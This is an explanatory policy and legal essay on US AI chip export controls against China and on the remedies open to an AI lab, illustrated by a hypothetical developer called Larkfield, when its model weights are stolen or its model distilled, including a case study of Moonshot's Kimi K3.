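China is short of computing power. According to Epoch AI's customs research, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no reason to make American policy look effective, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

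Chinese factories are far from replacing the chips that export controls block. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated that if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power from chips made in 2026 as China would.

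Smuggling narrows this gap but probably cannot close it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Chinese companies would need millions more chips to come close to the largest American cloud companies.

The best Chinese models are much closer to the best American ones than you would expect from a sevenfold difference in computing power. DeepSeek's researchers and an Anthropic executive, none of them neutral, have put the American lead at three to nine months.

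Critics take this as proof that the controls are futile. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had pushed Chinese customers towards Huawei. Ma Jihua, a Chinese industry analyst, told Global Times that successive restrictions had failed to halt China's progress and might speed up investment in Chinese chips. American chipmakers also lose sales that fund research. Their trade association says more than 70% of their revenue in 2025 came from customers abroad.

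Supporters reply that the best-known Chinese successes came from chips the controls had not yet covered. Allen and Goldston note that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule and could legally sell to China until October 2023. An earlier DeepSeek model reportedly used A100s bought before the controls began. R1 is good evidence that the first rule was badly drafted, but only weak evidence about what a stricter rule would do, especially since a company can keep using old chips for years.

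The critics' argument about Huawei is harder to dismiss. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese chipmakers supply about twice as much computing power as all legal imports, and the controls surely helped them find customers. Whether they can grow much further depends on other controls. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, but only if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. If Huawei can buy or smuggle them, or if Chinese companies learn to make enough of their own, the forecast won't hold and the critics' case will be much stronger.

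The United States has also relaxed some controls while tightening others. The January 2026 policy lets Chinese companies apply for Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20, a chip Nvidia weakened to comply with earlier controls. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, which 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly known clusters mainly used in December 2025. Regulators were still holding up H200 orders when ChinaTalk published its estimate in the spring.

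Nobody can measure the effect of the controls directly, because nobody can observe how many chips Chinese developers would have bought without them. Comparing China with the United States does not isolate the effect, since Chinese developers differ in other ways. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much revenue from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. With so much less revenue, they would have bought fewer chips than the US companies even without the controls.

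The United States banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. China's own government then restricted imports of the chip, so any shortage of H20s there after that summer was partly Beijing's choice.

The effect of a chip shortage on Chinese models is also hard to isolate, because engineers find ways around it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, according to The Straits Times, that distillation is attractive because the answer to one expensive question put to an American model can be used repeatedly. Shanghai and Shenzhen have encouraged techniques that need less computing power. Two people familiar with Chinese developers also credited better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Some of these improvements would have happened anyway, but the shortage may have prompted others, and those would hide part of the damage the controls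 did to China.

The gap between the best models may also be a poor measure of the controls' effect. A developer needs computing power to run hundreds of experiments, train its best model and then serve customers. A company short of chips can use most of them to train one impressive model and then limit how many people can use it. The controls would then cause slower service, fewer experiments and lost customers abroad long before they affected benchmark scores. The evidence on computing power fits this account better than it fits the claim that the controls have failed or that they have held China years behind.

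## Can the law undo or slow a transfer that has already happened?

Chip controls can limit what a competitor does with stolen weights, but they do not take the weights away. Unlike a thief whose stolen machine is recovered by the police, one who hands back a file may still have a copy, and so may everyone he sent it to. Larkfield therefore has its best chance of getting the weights back in the first few days.

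### What a court can order

Suppose Larkfield discovers on Monday that its engineer copied the weights to a drive on Friday and will fly to Shanghai on Wednesday. Under the U.S. Code, a judge can order a seizure without warning the engineer if Larkfield shows, among other things, that he would evade an ordinary order and would hide the files if he knew about the request. He must possess both the secret and the drive, and Larkfield must not have publicised its request. A federal officer takes the drive without Larkfield's staff taking part, and the court keeps it off any network until a hearing, normally within seven days. Anyone harmed by a wrongful seizure can sue Larkfield.

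A court-ordered seizure achieves little if an engineer has already sent the weights abroad, because American officers can't seize anything in Shanghai. It also can't be used against a cloud company that innocently stores the engineer's backup, because a judge can order one only against someone who took the secret by improper means or conspired to.

A court can also order a defendant to stop using the secret and to take "affirmative actions" to protect it. The statute does not mention deletion, but that phrase seems broad enough for an order to delete every copy and let an independent expert search the defendant's servers. If the competitor has used Larkfield's weights to build a new model, Larkfield would want that model deleted too. Consumer protection law offers a partial precedent. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete models it had trained on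 users' photos, but Everalbum was an American company that had agreed to a settlement.

A transfer of know-how is harder to undo because there may be no file to delete. A court can forbid the competitor to use a training method, but courts often end such a ban once the competitor could have developed the method on its own. If that would have taken nine months and the lawsuit takes three years, Larkfield can expect to recover only money.

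If exceptional circumstances would make a ban unfair, the court can let the use continue in return for a royalty. The royalty can last no longer than the ban could have. A judge might prefer this if hospitals had come to depend on the competitor's model. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can also make the thief pay Larkfield's legal fees.

Waiting to sue is risky because the statute treats continuing misappropriation as a single claim. If the competitor uses the same stolen method in a new model every year, Larkfield probably does not get another three years to sue with each new model.

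### When stolen weights become public

If the engineer posts the weights on a public website, they are probably no longer secret. Until 2016, the legal test was whether "the public" generally knew the information. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) now applies that test to people who could profit from the information. Secrets are therefore easier to lose, because it is enough that rival developers know where to download the file.

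In the 1990s, former members of the Church of Scientology posted its confidential documents online. According to EFF's *Misappropriation Of Trade Secrets*, a federal court in California held in *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995) that the person who first posts a secret may be liable, but someone who merely downloads it is not. The Digital Media Law Project's *Publishing Trade Secrets* describes a similar result in 2004, when a defendant who had posted a program that broke DVD encryption won because hundreds of other websites had posted it before he did.

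According to the same guide, a secret may survive if it appears only on an obscure site. Larkfield might therefore save its secret by getting the file removed within hours, before other developers notice it, though it would need luck. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody put them on a public file-sharing network. Meta used copyright notices to get some copies and links removed, but the weights kept circulating.

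This rule is hard on Larkfield, since a thief can destroy its right against everyone else with one upload. Without the rule, though, a student who downloaded a popular model could be liable for a theft she had never heard of. The thief remains liable for both taking and disclosing the secret, and the damages could equal the secret's entire value.

Publishing the weights does not reveal what data Larkfield used or most of what its engineers did. If the engineer also took training notes but has not shared them, the notes can still be trade secrets.

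### Can Larkfield sue a company that hosts the model?

Suppose an American cloud company, Brightwater, offers its customers a model from the Chinese competitor, and Larkfield believes the competitor built the model on stolen secrets. Larkfield would much rather sue Brightwater than the competitor, because Brightwater has American assets and will obey an American court.

Under the DTSA, Brightwater is liable for acquiring a secret if it knows or has reason to know that somebody obtained it improperly, and for using a secret if it knew or had reason to know this at the time of the use. A host that started innocently can therefore become liable if it continues after Larkfield has shown it the evidence. Seyfarth's *California Court Suggests Trade Secret Owners Must Notify Good Faith Acquirers* (2008) recommends, based on an earlier software dispute, that owners tell innocent users about the theft.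 A letter showing that Brightwater's file matches Larkfield's weights would likely give Brightwater reason to know of the theft, but one that only repeats newspaper reports may not.

Larkfield must also show that Brightwater acquired or used the secret itself. *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel Corp* (Rushing, 2010), a California appeals court opinion, explains why this can be difficult. Silvaco, which made software for simulating electronic circuits, accused a rival, CSI, of stealing its source code. It won a judgment against CSI and then sued CSI's customers, including Intel. Intel had run CSI's program but had only the machine-readable version and never saw the source code.

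The court held that running a program does not "use" its source code. It compared Intel to someone who eats a pie that a baker made from a stolen recipe. The diner has not used the recipe, even if he has heard the accusation against the baker. The court also worried that a different rule would expose every software buyer to a lawsuit. Patterson (2011) observes that buyers often know nothing about the secrets that went into a product.

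How far this helps Brightwater depends on what the competitor took:

- If it took a training method, Brightwater has only the finished model and is in much the same position as Intel. Larkfield could answer that Intel ran the program for itself, whereas Brightwater sells access to the model, and that *Motorola* treated marketing a product that embodies a secret as use.
- If it took the weights and renamed them, Brightwater has the secret on its own servers. It might argue that weights, like Intel's program, are numbers no human can read. But Intel won because the secret was the source code, which it never had. Here the secret is the weights.
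- If it distilled Larkfield's model, Brightwater has only the competitor's weights, and Larkfield may not have a trade secret at all.
- If Brightwater downloaded stolen weights after they became public, there was no secret left to take. A host that received them privately before the release, to be ready on launch day, would have a weaker defence.

The court in *Silvaco* applied California's trade-secret statute and acknowledged that some federal decisions might support the opposite conclusion. A federal judge deciding a DTSA claim could follow those decisions instead.

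### Does a thief's publication end export control?

The EAR's exemption for published material applies even if a thief published it. The current text in the eCFR's *Published* has no requirement about who posted the material or whether that person had the right to. The exemption excludes some encryption software and files for making guns.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew about this gap when it adopted the current definition. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) records a comment that the draft did not address posting "by someone other than the rightful owner." BIS agreed and replied that other laws dealt with such cases. Another commenter warned of "the risk of intentional abuse," but BIS kept the exemption.

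In 2015 the State Department proposed a stricter rule for military technology, under which material would enter the public domain only if an authorised official had approved its release. Thirty people complained about the idea to BIS, although BIS had not proposed it for the EAR. Export Law Blog objected that a person looking at a picture of a fighter jet online cannot know whether an official approved it. A similar rule for weights would have the same defect, because a downloader cannot tell whether a file's owner released it.

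Publication does not excuse earlier violations. If an engineer sent model weights to China in March without a required licence, then posted them publicly in May, prosecutors can still charge him for the March transfer.

A thief who posted Larkfield's weights could also have removed other companies' less capable closed models from 4E091, the short-lived export control on model weights. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the control also excluded closed models that developers made from published weights with limited further training.

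### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. Michael West Media's *Chinese startup unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) reported the company's claim that K3 performed nearly as well as Anthropic's Fable. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that he also accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Five days later Moonshot released the weights.

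Moonshot credited its own innovations. China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

The public evidence does not settle whether Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers. CyberScoop noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Anthropic had traced 3.4 million earlier exchanges to Moonshot, which makes the accusation plausible, but those involved older models. Fable was offline for everyone from 12 June until the end of that month. Unless Moonshot had special access, it could have questioned Fable for only a few days in June and about two weeks in July. That is long enough to collect millions of answers for a late stage of training, but such a short period makes it unlikely that K3 owes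 most of its ability to Fable.

Even if the accusation is entirely true, K3 does not contain Anthropic's weights. Anthropic would face the usual difficulty of showing that a model's answers contain a trade secret, and a company that downloads K3 is even further removed from any secret.

The EAR probably do not cover the K3 file either, because K3 comes from a Chinese developer and its weights are public. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) describes an unusual condition in its licence. A business that sells access to models, and whose group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This limits commercial use but does not stop anyone from passing the file on, so K3 still seems to count as published.

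The accusation came five days before the release, but Washington could have done little in that time. It might have pressed American websites not to host the file, but Moonshot could have posted it on a Chinese one. On release day, seven providers were offering K3 through the online marketplace OpenRouter.

US measures could still reach parts of Moonshot's business, although they can't stop the file itself. Semafor's technology editor argued that you "can't stop software at the border" and recommended stronger defences instead.

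Moonshot's licence requires large American cloud companies that host K3 to sign and pay for an agreement, which gives the government leverage over them. If Treasury froze Moonshot's property, these companies could not sign or pay without Treasury's permission. They would have to drop K3 or break the licence and hope that Moonshot did not sue. A private claimant with a judgment against Moonshot could also seize the payments they owe it. Smaller hosts need no agreement, so a freeze would affect them less.

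The US government can stop its own agencies and contractors from using K3. Fedasiuk would also require AI services to disclose which base model they use and where they process data. He expects disclosure to help companies that don't realise they rely on a Chinese model, but price-sensitive start-ups would probably keep using one.

A company in Brazil can run K3 on its own servers whatever the US government does. Buying access directly from Moonshot may become harder if sanctions make banks unwilling to handle the payment.

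*Future chips.* Chip controls cannot affect the training of K3, but they can affect its successor and limit who can run K3. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so holding them in memory takes about 20 H100s, and running the model takes more memory still. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that in July BIS was formally investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had obtained advanced American chips. If Moonshot did buy servers in Thailand, the supplier probably needed a licence, because Moonshot has its headquarters in China. The government could prove a licensing violation without showing that Moonshot copied anything to make K3.

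Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open-weight models while accusing Moonshot. This makes a broad ban on running K3 less likely than action against Moonshot itself.

### When would the threat of damages deter a thief?

If a lawsuit cannot recover the weights, it may still discourage the next theft. A company that cares only about money will be deterred if

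G < p × c × D

where G is its expected gain from the theft, p is the chance that the owner proves its case, c is the share of the award that the owner can collect, and D is the award.

The figures below are invented. Both companies would gain the same amount from Larkfield's weights, but one sells around the world and the other serves only its home state.

| | Global seller | Home-state supplier |
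|---|---|---|
| Expected gain (G) | $60 million | $60 million |
| Chance that Larkfield proves its case (p) | 50% | 50% |
| Share Larkfield can collect (c) | 80% | 2.5% |
| Award (D) | $180 million | $180 million |
| Expected payment (p × c × D) | $72 million | $2.25 million |
| Deterred? | Yes, narrowly | No |

If Larkfield's compensation equals the thief's gain and the court adds the maximum punitive damages of twice that amount, D is three times G, so the threat works only if p × c is more than one-third. That product is 40% for the global seller and 1.25% for the home-state supplier. Without punitive damages, D would equal G, and the theft would be worth the risk unless Larkfield were certain to win and collect everything.

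A bigger award would not deter the home-state supplier, because Larkfield can reach only $4.5 million of the supplier's assets. If the court awarded $1.8 billion, the share Larkfield could collect (c) would fall to 0.25%, and the expected payment would still be $2.25 million.

The global seller's position depends more on p. If it distilled the model instead of stealing the weights, Larkfield's chance of success might be 20%. The expected payment would be $28.8 million, and distilling would be worth the risk if the gain were the same. p also depends on whether the owner sues at all. No American developer appears to have sued a foreign company over distillation, so a distiller might reasonably put p close to zero.

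The formula leaves out some deterrents, such as prison for the people involved and a worldwide sales ban like the one that frightened Hytera. It also assumes that the thief wants money. A state that wants the weights for cyber operations or weapons design may not consider money at all, and it can repay a contractor for whatever an American court takes.

### How long each measure takes

Delay further weakens the threat of damages. If the global seller expects to pay its $72 million in seven years and discounts future payments at 10% a year, the payment is worth about $37 million today. That is less than the $60 million gain, although interest on the award would make up some of the difference.

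A lawsuit could realistically take seven years to get through appeal. Motorola sued Hytera in 2017 and won its appeal in 2024. Two-way radios stay on sale long enough for such a judgment to matter, but AI models can be replaced much faster. Moonshot released its K2 model in July 2025 and K3 a year later. A developer that kept up that pace would replace the disputed model about seven times before the appeal ended. Larkfield could ask for a preliminary injunction much sooner, but it would have to find a defendant who would obey it.

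Export controls can take effect much faster. Anthropic switched off its two newest models within hours of receiving Commerce's letter, and the November chip rule took effect three days after BIS put it on display. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), BIS's listing of Megaspeed applied as soon as the notice was open for public inspection, two days before its scheduled publication.

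These figures count only the time after the government made its decision. US authorities had opened their investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reports that in 2025 officials also identified dozens of Chinese companies selling restricted Nvidia chips to universities, but had not listed them by June 2026. By then BIS had gone its longest stretch in more than a decade without adding anyone to the Entity List.
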